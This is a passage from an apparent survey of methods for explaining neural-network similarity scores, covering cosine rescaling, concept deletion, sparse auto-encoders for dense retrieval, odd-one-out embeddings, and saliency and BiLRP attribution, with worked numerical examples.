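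Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (1, 1). The predictions are 2 and 0, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we double the first entry of every item vector and halve the second, and do the opposite to the user vector, the items become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and the user becomes (0.5, 2). The predictions are still 2 and 0, but the cosine between the items is now 0.88. The explanation of the cosine also changes, because the contributions of the two entries go from +0.5 and −0.5 to +0.94 and −0.06.

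Steck and colleagues show that training with one common penalty on the size of the predictions' weights does not favor any such rescaling over another. In a special case with as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, so each item is similar only to itself. In their simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, the item cosines differed greatly between rescalings, although the predictions were the same. Penalizing the user and item vectors separately gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the most meaningful ones.

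Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because training usually combines several penalties that each affect the scale of a layer's entries. Similarly, in a classifier with a linear head, doubling one entry of every hidden representation and halving the head's weights on that entry changes the cosine between two shirts without changing any label score.

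As one remedy, Steck and colleagues suggest training the network on the cosine itself. Bouhsine (2026) argues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that if training keeps every vector at length 1, rescaling is no longer possible, because it would change the lengths. He adds that scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, since the arbitrary scales have already affected their directions. Many networks that match images with text, and many sentence encoders, normalise their vectors during training.

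His proof isn't quite right, because stretching one entry can make up for shrinking another. The vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first entries by 1.22 and their second entries by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. But when many vectors point in varied directions, a single rescaling usually won't preserve all their lengths, so normalising during training should remove most of the arbitrariness.

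This makes a high cosine between two shirts weaker evidence that the network treats them alike when it chooses a label, though one can still explain the cosine that a particular network produces.

### Explaining a group of same-label examples

A single pair may be unusual, so a person might prefer to know why the images in a whole class are similar. Roberts and colleagues compute the deletion scores for every pair in a group G and average them:

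e_G = [1 / (|G|(|G| − 1)/2)] Σ_{i<j} e(a_i, a_j).

A group of 250 garments has 31,125 pairs. The group can be a class, a cluster, or a set of search results. With search results, one can average over only the pairs that include the query.

This average strongly favors a concept that every image contains. If the directions are at right angles and have length 1, and similarity is measured by the dot product, a concept's score for a pair is twice the product of its two coordinates, which is zero unless both images contain it. If a fraction p of the images in a large group contain the concept at strength s, both images in a pair contain it with probability about p², so its average score is about 2p²s².

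Suppose a studio background appears in every photograph at strength 1, and stripes appear in 30% of them at strength 3. The background scores 2. Stripes score 2 × 0.3² × 3² = 1.62, so they rank lower even though they are three times as strong where they occur. Roberts and colleagues find that background concepts, such as contrast between garment and background, rank prominently. They suggest correcting for how uniformly a concept occurs.

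A simple correction would be to subtract each concept's average score across pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset. The background would then score about zero, and the remaining concepts would show why shirts are more similar to each other than to other garments. The uncorrected ranking is still the right one for a shop that wants to know how much the background affects its recommendations.

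Averages can also hide differences between pairs. With cosine similarity, grass may get a positive score when both dogs are on grass and a negative score when only one is. These scores can cancel out, so a group average near zero doesn't show that grass is irrelevant. Reporting the spread of the scores, or how often each sign occurs, would reveal such cases.

Roberts and colleagues also used deletion scores to find groups of garments. They compared a striped long-sleeved shirt with the other garments in their collection and plotted the resulting lists of scores, with similar lists close together. In one cluster of garments similar to the shirt, the main concepts were the neckline, contrast and stripes, and a random sample consisted of striped T-shirts. In a cluster of dissimilar garments, the concepts that most reduced similarity were striped long-sleeved shirts and T-shirts with a central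 print, and a random sample contained only printed T-shirts. These checks suggest that the lists make sense, but they cover only two clusters, which the researchers selected.

### Reweighting concepts and finding similar reasons

Dividing a score among concepts also lets a user change the score. In CSIM, a user can multiply each coordinate by a weight before the program computes the cosine. A weight of 0 removes a concept. Removing grass from the two dogs' codes makes both codes (2, 0) and raises their CSIM score from 0.894 to 1.

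To test this, Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues learned a dictionary of 100 concepts from one collection of clothes and applied it to another. They looked through the concepts and kept 59 that seemed relevant to clothing. For each comparison in the table, they either removed the concepts that distinguish the two kinds of garment or kept only those. The numbers are average similarities over random pairs.

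| Comparison | All concepts | 59 chosen concepts | Distinguishing concepts removed | Only distinguishing concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and solids | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| V-neck and crew neck | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Florals and stripes | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Long and short sleeves | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Slim and pleated | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

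Every score moved in the intended direction, partly because removing the entries on which two codes differ usually raises their cosine. The results are still evidence that the chosen concepts separate these garments and that they also apply to a new collection. Removing the neckline concepts had almost no effect, probably because patterns and other features dominated the comparison. The experiment didn't test whether the new scores match what shoppers consider similar.

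Weights can only adjust properties that the codes contain. The researchers compared photographs with altered copies, using a dictionary of 1,000 concepts. As one would want, CSIM scored plain white images low (0.069) and mirror images high (0.995). But it also gave greyscale copies 0.997 and copies with inverted colours 0.956, so a customer who cares about hue would have little to reweight. The researchers attribute this to DINOv3's embeddings, which supply the information for the codes.

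Deletion scores can also be used to find pairs that are alike for the same reason. Roberts and colleagues rank candidate pairs by the dot product of each candidate's deletion scores with those of a given pair. Besides the striped shirts described earlier, their examples include matches on dark colours, necklines and sleeves.

Using the dot product for this ranking favours pairs with large scores overall. The two dogs have the list (9.2, 1.2) for fur and grass. A pair with (10, 0) is similar for almost the same reason, but its dot product with the dogs' list is 92, lower than the 124.8 for a pair with (12, 12), which owes half its similarity to grass. Ranking by cosine puts the (10, 0) pair first, at 0.99 against 0.79, so cosine seems a better choice when the reasons matter more than the size of the score.

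### Explaining search results

Many search systems use the same kind of score in a dense retriever, a network that turns queries and passages into embeddings and ranks passages by their dot product or cosine with the query. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, explain one such network, SimLM, with a sparse auto-encoder. They trained the auto-encoder on SimLM's embeddings of 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries, and gave it 32 times as many concepts as an embedding has entries. A language model described each concept in a few words after reading the 30 passages that activated it most.

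They also built a search method, CL-SR, that compares the codes directly. A query q and a passage d get the score

s(q, d) = Σ_i f_q(i) f_d(i) idf(i),

where i runs over the concepts active in both. The functions f_q and f_d grow with a concept's activation but level off, so that one very strong concept can't decide the ranking alone. The last factor is the inverse document frequency, idf(i) = log(|D| / (1 + n_i)), where |D| is the number of passages and n_i is the number that activate concept i. It is close to zero for a concept that nearly every passage activates.

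This factor deals with the same problem as the studio background. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest concept was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", with an activation of 4.943. Weighting reduced that activation to 0 and raised that of a concept for financial and social benchmarks of 1960 from 0.903 to 5.801, the highest in the passage. The weighted list describes the passage much better, but it is less faithful to SimLM's score, which doesn't use these weights.

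The search results give a rough idea of how much the cross terms matter. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of a score that is 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on, and 0 if it isn't in the top ten. The two columns are for auto-encoders with an average of 32 and 128 active concepts per text.

| Ranking by | 32 concepts | 128 concepts |
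|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM embeddings | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| Embeddings rebuilt from the codes | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| Dot product of the codes | 0.274 | 0.316 |
| CL-SR | 0.343 | 0.368 |

The residual causes the fall from 0.411 to 0.371. The further fall to 0.316 comes from comparing only matching coordinates, which leaves out the cross terms and the decoder's offset. CL-SR also keeps at most 24 or 65 concepts per passage to save space, which may account for some of this further fall. A list of shared concepts with multiplied activations can therefore miss much of what SimLM uses to rank passages. The weights in CL-SR recover most of the lost search quality, but they use a different score.

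Park and colleagues tested the concept descriptions with six graduate students in machine learning. Given a list of concepts and activations, the students picked the right passage out of ten in 94.3% of 600 trials, although the nine others were random and so probably easy to rule out. In another 600 trials, they saw a query, two passages and the concepts for all three, and predicted which passage SimLM ranked higher with 90% to 94% accuracy. Since they could also read the passages and there was no comparison group without the concepts, it isn't clear how much the concepts helped. The most convincing result is for pairs in which SimLM wrongly ranked an irrelevant passage above the correct one. The students predicted SimLM's ranking in 92% of these cases, even though reading the text alone would tend to suggest the opposite ranking.

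One of the paper's examples shows that a list of shared concepts can mislead. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and missed the correct one, which explained that viruses need a living host. Park and colleagues attribute this to a concept for the immune system that the query shared with the wrong passage. The query lacked the correct passage's concept for viruses that need host cells.

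The listed activations don't clearly support this diagnosis. Multiplying the two values for each concept that the query and the wrong passage share, then adding the products, gives about 29. The query and the correct passage share the concepts for pathogens and for living, and these two alone give about 35. The wrong passage would reach 37 if two concepts with identical descriptions but different numbers are the same. The lists contain only the strongest concepts, after weighting, so the rest of the explanation may lie in weaker concepts, cross terms or the residual. Adding up the contributions and comparing the total with SimLM's own score would show whether the immune-system concept was enough to cause the error.

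In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise CL-SR for searching less well than SimLM and for being evaluated on the same collection of passages it was trained on. Their method applies an auto-encoder to each token rather than to the whole passage, adds up the codes, and ranks passages with BM25, a classical keyword-search formula that CL-SR also adapts. They trained the auto-encoder on general web text. The method ranked passages at least as well as the original cosine similarity for both tested retrievers that normally represent each text as a single vector.

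This helps search, but it makes the method less suitable for explaining the cosine. A score that ranks passages better than the cosine must differ from it on some of them, and for those passages the concepts behind the new score can't fully explain the cosine.

### Concepts that a passage only implies

A passage's code may contain only broad concepts. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query and a document that are both about triangles, circles and tangents. An ordinary sparse auto-encoder found one shared concept, "Step-by-step guides for technical tasks", which describes the style of the texts but not the geometry.

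Their system tries to bring out more specific concepts in four steps:

1. A language model writes a summary, a statement of purpose, and a set of questions and answers for each of 11,796 documents from question-and-answer sites. The retriever turns these texts into embeddings.
2. Three small networks learn to predict these embeddings from the embedding of the document alone. For a new document, they produce three extra "views" without any further writing.
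3. A sparse auto-encoder, trained on queries, documents and the written texts, turns the query, the document and its views into codes over one dictionary.
4. The explanation lists the concepts that are active in the query and in either the document or at least one of its views.

For the geometry example, the system listed circle tangency, lines meeting circles, triangles in circles, and constraints on segment lengths. The last two were active only in the views, not in the document's own code.

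The retriever's score may not depend on them, because the retriever compares the query with the original document embedding and does not use the views. In a separate experiment, adding the views' similarities to the score of one retriever, e5-large, raised its average result on seven search benchmarks from 61.5 to 64.2 out of 100. The views therefore help to identify relevant documents in ways the original score does not, and a concept found only in a view could be relevant to the query without having affected that score.

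Cai and colleagues test this by removing the selected concepts from the original document embedding and measuring how far its cosine with the query falls. They can't just subtract each concept's coordinate, because a concept found only in a view has a coordinate of zero in the document. They point out that a zero coordinate doesn't mean the embedding is at right angles to the concept's direction. For example, the dog on the sofa has a grass coordinate of zero, but its vector has a dot product of 1.2 with the grass direction.

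Xetrieval therefore uses a projection, which removes everything in the embedding that lies along the selected directions. For the dog on grass, subtracting fur leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still has a dot product of 1.2 with the other dog. Projecting out fur leaves (0, 0.8), and the dot product falls to 0. In the paper's tests, Xetrieval's concepts had a stronger effect on the original score than the same number of concepts from an ordinary auto-encoder.

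Projection measures the effect of a set of concepts but doesn't divide the score among them. Projecting fur out of the dog on grass lowers the dot product by 5.2, and projecting out grass instead lowers it by 2.64. These drops add up to 7.84, more than the whole score of 5.2, because each projection removes the overlap between the two directions. The tests therefore support Xetrieval's lists as a whole, but they don't show how much circle tangency or any other single concept contributed to a result.

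## Concept coordinates fitted to similarity choices

The methods described so far learn concepts from a layer's vectors and then divide a similarity score among those concepts. Another approach is to start from the similarities and look for properties that would produce them. S3BERT learned from similarity scores, but only for aspects of meaning that its designers had chosen in advance. Psychologists have long had methods that find such properties without a predefined list.

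### Additive clustering

Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie proposed additive clustering in 1979. Their model gives items i and j the similarity

s_ij = Σ_k w_k p_ik p_jk + c,

where p_ik is 1 if item i has property k and 0 if it doesn't, w_k is the property's non-negative weight, and c is a constant for whatever all the items have in common. Similarity is therefore a weighted count of shared properties, as in Tversky's contrast model without the distinctive features. If stripes weigh 0.5, collars weigh 0.3 and c is 0.1, two striped shirts with collars score 0.9. One of them and a striped T-shirt score 0.6.

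The fitting program receives only the table of similarities, from which it has to work out the weights and which items have which property. A person then names each property by looking at the items that have it. Unlike k-means clusters, the groups of items that share a property can overlap, so a shirt can belong to both "striped" and "collared". But yes-or-no membership can't show that one shirt is more boldly striped than another. The search is also hard, because n items can form 2ⁿ groups.

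### Choosing the odd one out

A newer approach replaces the table of similarities with choices among three items. *VICE* (2022), which introduces a method for fitting concepts to such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. A participant picks the most similar pair, which leaves the third object as the odd one out. Someone who pairs the suit with the car has probably noticed that both are manufactured. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two, much as Poland and Norway did in Tversky's question about Austria, so researchers collect choices with many different third objects.

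Researchers can compute a neural network's similarity choice by taking the dot product of the hidden representations for each pair of examples and selecting the pair with the highest value.

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) turns choices into coordinates with a method called SPoSE, for sparse positive similarity embedding. Each object i gets a vector x_i with no negative entries. The probability of pairing i with j, when the third object is k, is

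P(i, j) = exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)].

Training adjusts the vectors to minimise −Σ log P over the observed choices plus a penalty on the sum of all the entries. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, as it does in an L1 auto-encoder.

Suppose the dimensions are "food" and "red", and the vectors are (1.5, 1) for a strawberry, (1.5, 0) for a banana and (0, 1) for a fire engine. The dot products are 2.25 for the two fruits, 1 for the two red things, and 0 for the banana and the fire engine. The model pairs the fruits with probability 0.72 and the red things with probability 0.21. Without the food dimension, these probabilities become 0.21 and 0.58.

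Each dimension is a separate axis, so the dot product is exactly the sum of one product per dimension, with no cross terms. However, this sum is the similarity in the fitted embedding, which only approximates the similarity in the network.

The two constraints make the dimensions nameable. Without them, the axes could point anywhere, since a rotation preserves dot products. Turning (1, 0) by 45 degrees one way gives (0.71, 0.71), whose entries sum to 1.41 instead of 1, so its penalty is larger. Turning it the other way gives (0.71, −0.71), which the method doesn't allow because one entry is negative.

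When scores can't be negative, two images can't be similar because both score negatively on a dimension, so a person can name the dimension from the images that score highest on it. Sparsity leaves each image with only a few active dimensions, so the top images are less likely to share a confusing mixture of properties.

### Seventy dimensions of an image classifier

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) fits one embedding to a network's choices and another to people's. The network is VGG-16, an older image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the paper uses its last layer before the output. The images come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. A variational method fits both embeddings, learning a distribution for each entry instead of a single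 value.

| | VGG-16 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 24,102 | 1,854 |
| Choices | 20 million | 4.7 million |
| Dimensions | 70 | 68 |
| Share of variance in similarities captured | 84.0% | 82.9% |
| Dimensions that raters found unclear | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Most common kinds of dimension | visual, or visual and semantic mixed | semantic |

Two experts sorted the dimensions into semantic, visual, mixed and unclear. Semantic dimensions concern what an object is or what people know about it, such as food, technology or softness. Visual dimensions concern appearance, such as round, green or stringy. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people, who had only a few mixed ones. VGG-16 and four other networks had larger shares of visual and mixed dimensions. The visual bias was even stronger in VGG-16's earlier layers.

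A name based on the top images can be wrong, so Mahner and colleagues tested what the dimensions respond to. They first fitted a linear regression that predicts each dimension from the layer's activations, which let them score new images. The regression explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension and more than 85% in most. They then used it in three ways:

1. **Heatmaps.** They marked the image regions that most affected a dimension's score. The regions generally fitted the dimension's name.
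2. **Generated images.** They used an image generator to produce pictures with the highest possible score on a dimension. These pictures also showed the properties that people had named.
3. **Edited images.** They changed an object's colour, shape or background and checked how the scores moved. The results largely matched their predictions.

Only the edits separate properties that usually occur together, such as green and organic. The generated images and the original labels concern only the high end of a dimension, so a dimension could pass the image test as "animal" and still give low scores to many animals. Mahner and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency when they compared the network's embedding directly with the human one. The network's dimensions only approximated the human ones and were less consistent than a dimension for a single property should be.

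The 2024 preprint of the study reports a correlation of 0.55 between the human and network similarities. It also describes a test much like concept deletion, in which the researchers removed each dimension in turn and recorded how much the predicted probability of a choice changed, as with the food dimension above. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for the network's, so a person and VGG-16 can pick the same odd one out for different reasons.

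### What the choices leave out

A choice records which pair is most similar but not by how much. Cosines of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 lead to the same choice as cosines of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.10. Combining many choices recovers some of the lost information, since a very similar pair will be chosen with almost any third image. But any transformation that keeps the similarities in the same order leaves all the network's choices unchanged, so the choices alone can't determine the similarity values.

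A property that all the images share equally also disappears from the embedding. If every photograph has a studio background with strength 1, the background adds 1 to all three dot products, which multiplies every term in the formula for P by the same number and cancels out. The sparsity penalty would then push the background dimension to zero. Averaging deletion scores over a group, by contrast, can rank such a background first. An odd-one-out embedding is therefore useful for finding what makes some pairs more similar than others, but a shop can't use it to rule out that the background affects its similarity scores.

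The triplets also contain few or no same-label pairs. VGG-16's images included 13 of each object, but researchers drew the triplets at random from the whole set, so only about 30,000 of the 20 million would be expected to contain two images of the same object, and only about five to contain three. People saw a single image of each object, so their triplets contain no such pairs. A dimension that only distinguishes one striped shirt from another would therefore barely improve the embedding's fit to the choices.

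Drawing all three images from one class would help, because every image would then have the "shirt" property to roughly the same degree. That property would mostly cancel, and the choice would depend on stripes and necklines instead. This is easy to do for a network, since a computer can generate as many choices as needed. If the layer has collapsed, though, the three similarities will be nearly equal and the choices will depend on tiny differences.

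### Factorising the similarities themselves

Researchers who have access to the network's similarities don't need to reduce them to choices. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, factorise the whole table of similarities S as

S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative entries in W.

Row i of W holds the coordinates of item i, and the similarity of two items is the dot product of their rows. This model is close to additive clustering with graded membership, since the length of each column replaces the weight w_k. It is also a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, but it reconstructs the similarities between inputs instead of a layer's activations.

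The method sets the number of dimensions by hiding some of the similarities and finding which number best predicts them. Across seven datasets of human judgements, brain recordings, word associations and network activations, this number ranged from 2 to 268. In the datasets where nearly all pairs had a measured similarity, the dimensions explained a median of 88% of the variance. For CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, the dimensions included colour and whether something is alive.

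The table of similarities can't contain negative numbers, so for layers with negative activations the method uses exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), with σ set to 0.4 times the median distance between images. Two images at the median distance then have a similarity of 0.04, and two at a quarter of that distance have 0.82. This measure keeps the size of similarities but mostly reflects differences among close pairs, so an explanation of it won't necessarily explain the cosine similarity.

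In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), much the same team applied this factorisation to 162 vision models, using 12 images of each THINGS object and 50 dimensions per model. They measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models and asked people to label a sample of 1,059 dimensions. People found no clear property in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Of the latter, 80% were semantic or mixed.

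Because each object had several images, the researchers could also separate variance between objects from variance among images of the same object. About 78% of the variance was between objects for the 10% of dimensions that recurred most, while about 71% was within objects for the 10% that recurred least. Only variation within an object can explain why two photographs of a shirt are more alike than two others, so the dimensions that matter most for pairs with the same label tend to be the ones people can't name.

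These hard-to-name dimensions still matter, because how often a dimension recurred had almost no relation to how much it contributed to a model's similarities. The factorisation may cause some of the difficulty in naming them, since the researchers say it can't recover features that share directions in a layer. A sparse auto-encoder might find nameable concepts in the same variation.

### Asking a language model to choose

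The odd-one-out method uses only a model's choices, so researchers can apply it to a model whose hidden representations they can't access. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave about 4.7 million THINGS triplets to each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received them as written descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received them as images. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match an earlier embedding of human choices.

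The table shows how often each embedding predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The ceiling is an estimate of the best possible accuracy, given that answers to the same triplet vary.

| Source of choices | Accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

All three embeddings had dimensions for animals, food and technology. The models had more specific categories than people did, such as vegetables, headwear and frozen treats. People had more dimensions for colour and shape, including white, red and tubular. This pattern differs from VGG-16's visual bias, perhaps partly because ChatGPT-3.5 never saw the images.

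The similarity judgements a model states can differ from the similarity of its hidden representations. Du and colleagues compared the two in open models, where they could measure both. Similarities based on stated choices correlated with those based on cosine distance at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text. For Qwen2-VL, the stated choices were also much closer to human judgements (0.70, against 0.42 for the cosine). Dimensions fitted to a model's answers may therefore look sensible to people while explaining little about why two of its embeddings are close.

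Other researchers use the method to describe the human side of a comparison with language models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) takes a human embedding of 128 concepts, finds that 30 dimensions cover at least 95% of its variance, and uses 30 dimensions for the language models' embeddings too.

### Changing the similarities instead of explaining them

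Human choices can also serve as training data. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) showed that a linear transformation learned from one set of human similarity judgements brought networks closer to people on two other sets. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, built on this idea with AligNet, which distils human similarity structure into vision models:

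1. Fit a linear transformation of a large vision model's representations to human odd-one-out choices on THINGS, including how uncertain people were. The result is the teacher.
2. Group ImageNet images into clusters by their teacher representations, and use the clusters to draw triplets in which two images are usually more closely related than the third.
3. Have the teacher assign a probability to each of the three pairs. Unlike a bare choice, these probabilities show whether the decision was close.
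4. Train other vision models, the students, to match the probabilities by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

They tested the students on new human choices at three levels. Coarse triplets contain broadly different things, fine triplets come from within one category, and boundary triplets test where a category ends. The table gives the range of accuracies across models, and its last column gives a ceiling based on agreement among people. A model can exceed this ceiling because its target is the majority answer.

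| Level | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The gains were largest for coarse triplets. On fine triplets, which are the closest to same-label comparisons, most models improved, but none scored above the 62.9% that DINOv1 had reached without the training. This would be expected, since the teacher was fitted to choices among different kinds of object.

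AligNet changes a network's similarities rather than explaining the original ones. Before AligNet training, one student network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, lizards were closer to other animals. "Both are animals" might be a good explanation of why the new network treats a lizard and a dog as similar, but it would hide the old network's reliance on texture and background.

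The new similarities may be easier to explain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* examined nine models that had gone through this kind of training and found that the dimensions of eight had become more like those of other models. Dimensions that models share are usually easier to name, but the paper didn't report whether people could name more of a model's dimensions after the training. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle both images and text, using SPoSE dimensions fitted to human choices as the target.

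## Tracing similarity to attributes and regions of the inputs

A concept coordinate gives the strength of a property in a hidden representation, but it doesn't show which part of the input produced it. A high stripe coordinate could come from a shirt's sleeves or from a blind behind the shirt. Another group of methods therefore traces the similarity to attributes or regions of the inputs. These methods explain the network's own similarity score, so they can also account for similarity that a concept dictionary would leave in the residual.

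### Masking one image

A simple way to find the important parts of an image is to cover them and see how far the similarity score falls. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, use this as the first stage of a method called SANE (Salient Attributes for Network Explanation). To explain why a query image matches a reference image, SANE does the following:

1. It makes 2,000 random masks. Each starts as an 8 × 8 grid in which every cell has an even chance of staying visible, and the program then enlarges the grid to fit the image.
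2. It applies each mask to the query, leaves the reference unchanged, and computes the cosine between the two embeddings.
3. For each pixel, it averages the scores of the masked images that hid that pixel. A low average means that the pixel was important.

The result is a saliency map of the query. Swapping the two images gives a map of the reference, which can highlight something different.

Plummer and colleagues also tried masking both images. They warn that this can give conflicting results if, for example, the network treats two garments as similar when both have a special button or when neither does. Hiding one button then lowers the score, but hiding both leaves it high. Subtracting fur from both dogs in the earlier example had a similar effect on the Euclidean distance. The researchers tested the maps by removing pixels in order of importance and measuring the average normalised similarity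 score, where lower is better. On clothes, masking only the query gave better maps, scoring 46.8 out of 100 against 50.6 for masking both images. On animals, masking both was slightly better, at 73.8 against 74.9.

*Found in Translation* (2025) explains face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. Its method removes one named part of the face from both images, records the change in similarity, and multiplies that change by a weight based on the part's general importance. With ten parts, the top-ranked part has ten times the weight of the last, so the final map reflects this general ranking as well as the measured effect on the pair.

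Masking can also raise the similarity score. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports this for some pairs, typically when the mask covered hair. Most likely, the hair differed between the two photographs and had been lowering the score.

### From a region to a word

A map may show little that a person didn't already know. Plummer and colleagues give the example of a necklace that matches a ring. The map highlights the necklace, which is the only thing in the picture, but the useful information is that the two pieces have a similar colour.

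SANE therefore adds an attribute, such as "golden". A second network, trained on labelled images, gives each attribute a confidence score and a map of where it appears. During training, this network also learns to make the map of at least one correct attribute resemble the saliency map. SANE then ranks the attributes by

e = φ₁ â + φ₂ cos(m, n) + φ₃ TCAV,

where â is the confidence that the query has the attribute, m is the saliency map and n is the attribute's map. The last term uses the attribute's concept activation vector. It measures how often a small step in that direction has a positive effect on the similarity network's predictions. The researchers chose the weights φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ by a search on held-out data.

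Suppose all three weights are 1. If "striped" has a confidence of 0.3, a map overlap of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.6, it scores 1.7. If "blue" has 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, it scores 1.5. The overlaps are equal because the stripes and the blue cover the same shirt, so the choice between the two attributes depends on confidence and sensitivity, neither of which uses the reference image. SANE would still score "striped" higher than "blue" if the reference were a plain blue shirt.

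Tests of SANE used 20,000 pairs of images from each of two datasets. Polyvore Outfits contains fashion products with 205 attributes, and the network being explained scores how well two items go together. Animals with Attributes 2 has 85 attributes, and its network learned to place animals of the same type close together, so this case is more relevant to same-label pairs.

For the deletion test, SANE picks the attribute that best explains the similarity from those the query has. The researchers replace the query with images that lack this attribute but are otherwise as similar as possible, and average the change in similarity score over five replacements. For the insertion test, SANE picks from the attributes the query lacks, and the replacement images have the chosen attribute. The table gives the relative change in similarity as a percentage. If the explanation is good, similarity should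 fall a lot on deletion and rise a lot on insertion.

| Attribute chosen by | Fashion, insertion | Fashion, deletion | Animals, insertion | Animals, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.3 | −6.3 | 2.1 | −8.5 |
| Attribute classifier | 25.9 | −8.1 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Concept sensitivity alone | 28.0 | −8.5 | 3.4 | −22.0 |
| SANE without concept sensitivity | 27.1 | −10.9 | 6.0 | −10.7 |
| Full SANE | 31.5 | −11.8 | 6.2 | −24.1 |

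The full method did best on every measure, but two comparisons make its results less impressive. On fashion, inserting a random attribute raised the score by 25.3%, so most of SANE's 31.5% gain probably comes from swapping the image. On animals, concept sensitivity alone, which ranks attributes the same way for every pair, accounted for nearly all of the fall on deletion. SANE may therefore identify which attributes matter to the network in general without explaining much about why two particular animals are similar.

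Colours allow a cleaner test because researchers can change them directly. SANE attributed the match between a white dress and black leggings to their colours. Changing the dress to most other colours lowered the pair's score, but changing it to black raised the score. The example also shows that two garments needn't share the attributes SANE identifies, since a contrast between them can raise the network's score.

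*Sim2Word* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) also combines saliency maps with words. It uses counterfactual explanations, which show how the result would change if some of the visual evidence were missing. For faces, it lists the five most characteristic attributes and describes the top one in a sentence, such as "The most characteristic attribute is the pointy nose". A saliency map alone could mark the nose, but not show whether its shape, size or colour mattered.

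### Two concepts under one mask

Masking is poorly suited to separating the contributions of concepts that occupy the same place. Suppose stripes contribute 4 to the dot product between two shirts and the colour blue contributes 3. Covering the front of one shirt removes both and lowers the dot product by 7. It would also fall by 7 if blue contributed all 7 and stripes nothing. No mask can distinguish these cases when every striped pixel is also part of the blue shirt. Concept deletion can distinguish them if the dictionary has separate directions for stripes and blue, because it changes the hidden representation instead of the pixels.

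A property can also appear in several places. If both sleeves are striped, covering one may hardly affect the similarity score because the network can still detect stripes on the other. SANE's random masks reduce this problem by hiding about half the image at a time. Other properties, such as overall brightness, don't belong to any region. A partly covered image may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, so the mask itself may cause part of the fall in similarity.

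### Following similarity back to pairs of regions

A saliency map of one image doesn't show what each region matched in the other. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced a method called BiLRP that does, and it needs no masks. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides one activation among the parts of an input by working backwards through the network. For two images x and x′, BiLRP has four steps:

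1. Take entry m of the embedding of x. Pass its value back through the layers, with each neuron dividing its amount among the neurons that feed into it, according to how much they contributed. This gives a relevance R_m(i) for each region i.
2. Do the same for entry m of the embedding of x′, which gives R′_m(j) for each region j.
3. Multiply the relevance of every region in x by the relevance of every region in x′.
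4. Repeat this for every entry of the embedding and add up the products.

The result for regions i and j is

R(i, j) = Σ_m R_m(i) R′_m(j),

or, for the whole table of pairs,

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σ_m LRP(φ_m, x) ⊗ LRP(φ_m, x′),

where φ_m is entry m of the embedding and ⊗ means multiplying every item in one list by every item in the other.

For example, suppose two dog photographs have embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 2), whose dot product is 8. In the first photograph, the dog's head contributes (2, 0) to the embedding and the grass contributes (1, 1). In the second, the head contributes (2, 1) and the sofa contributes (0, 1).

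| | Head in second photograph | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| **Head in first photograph** | 4 | 0 |
| **Grass** | 3 | 1 |

The four contributions add up to 8. The match between the grass and the other dog's head contributes 3 of the 8, much like the cross term between grass and fur. A saliency map could mark the grass as important, but it wouldn't show that the grass had matched a head.

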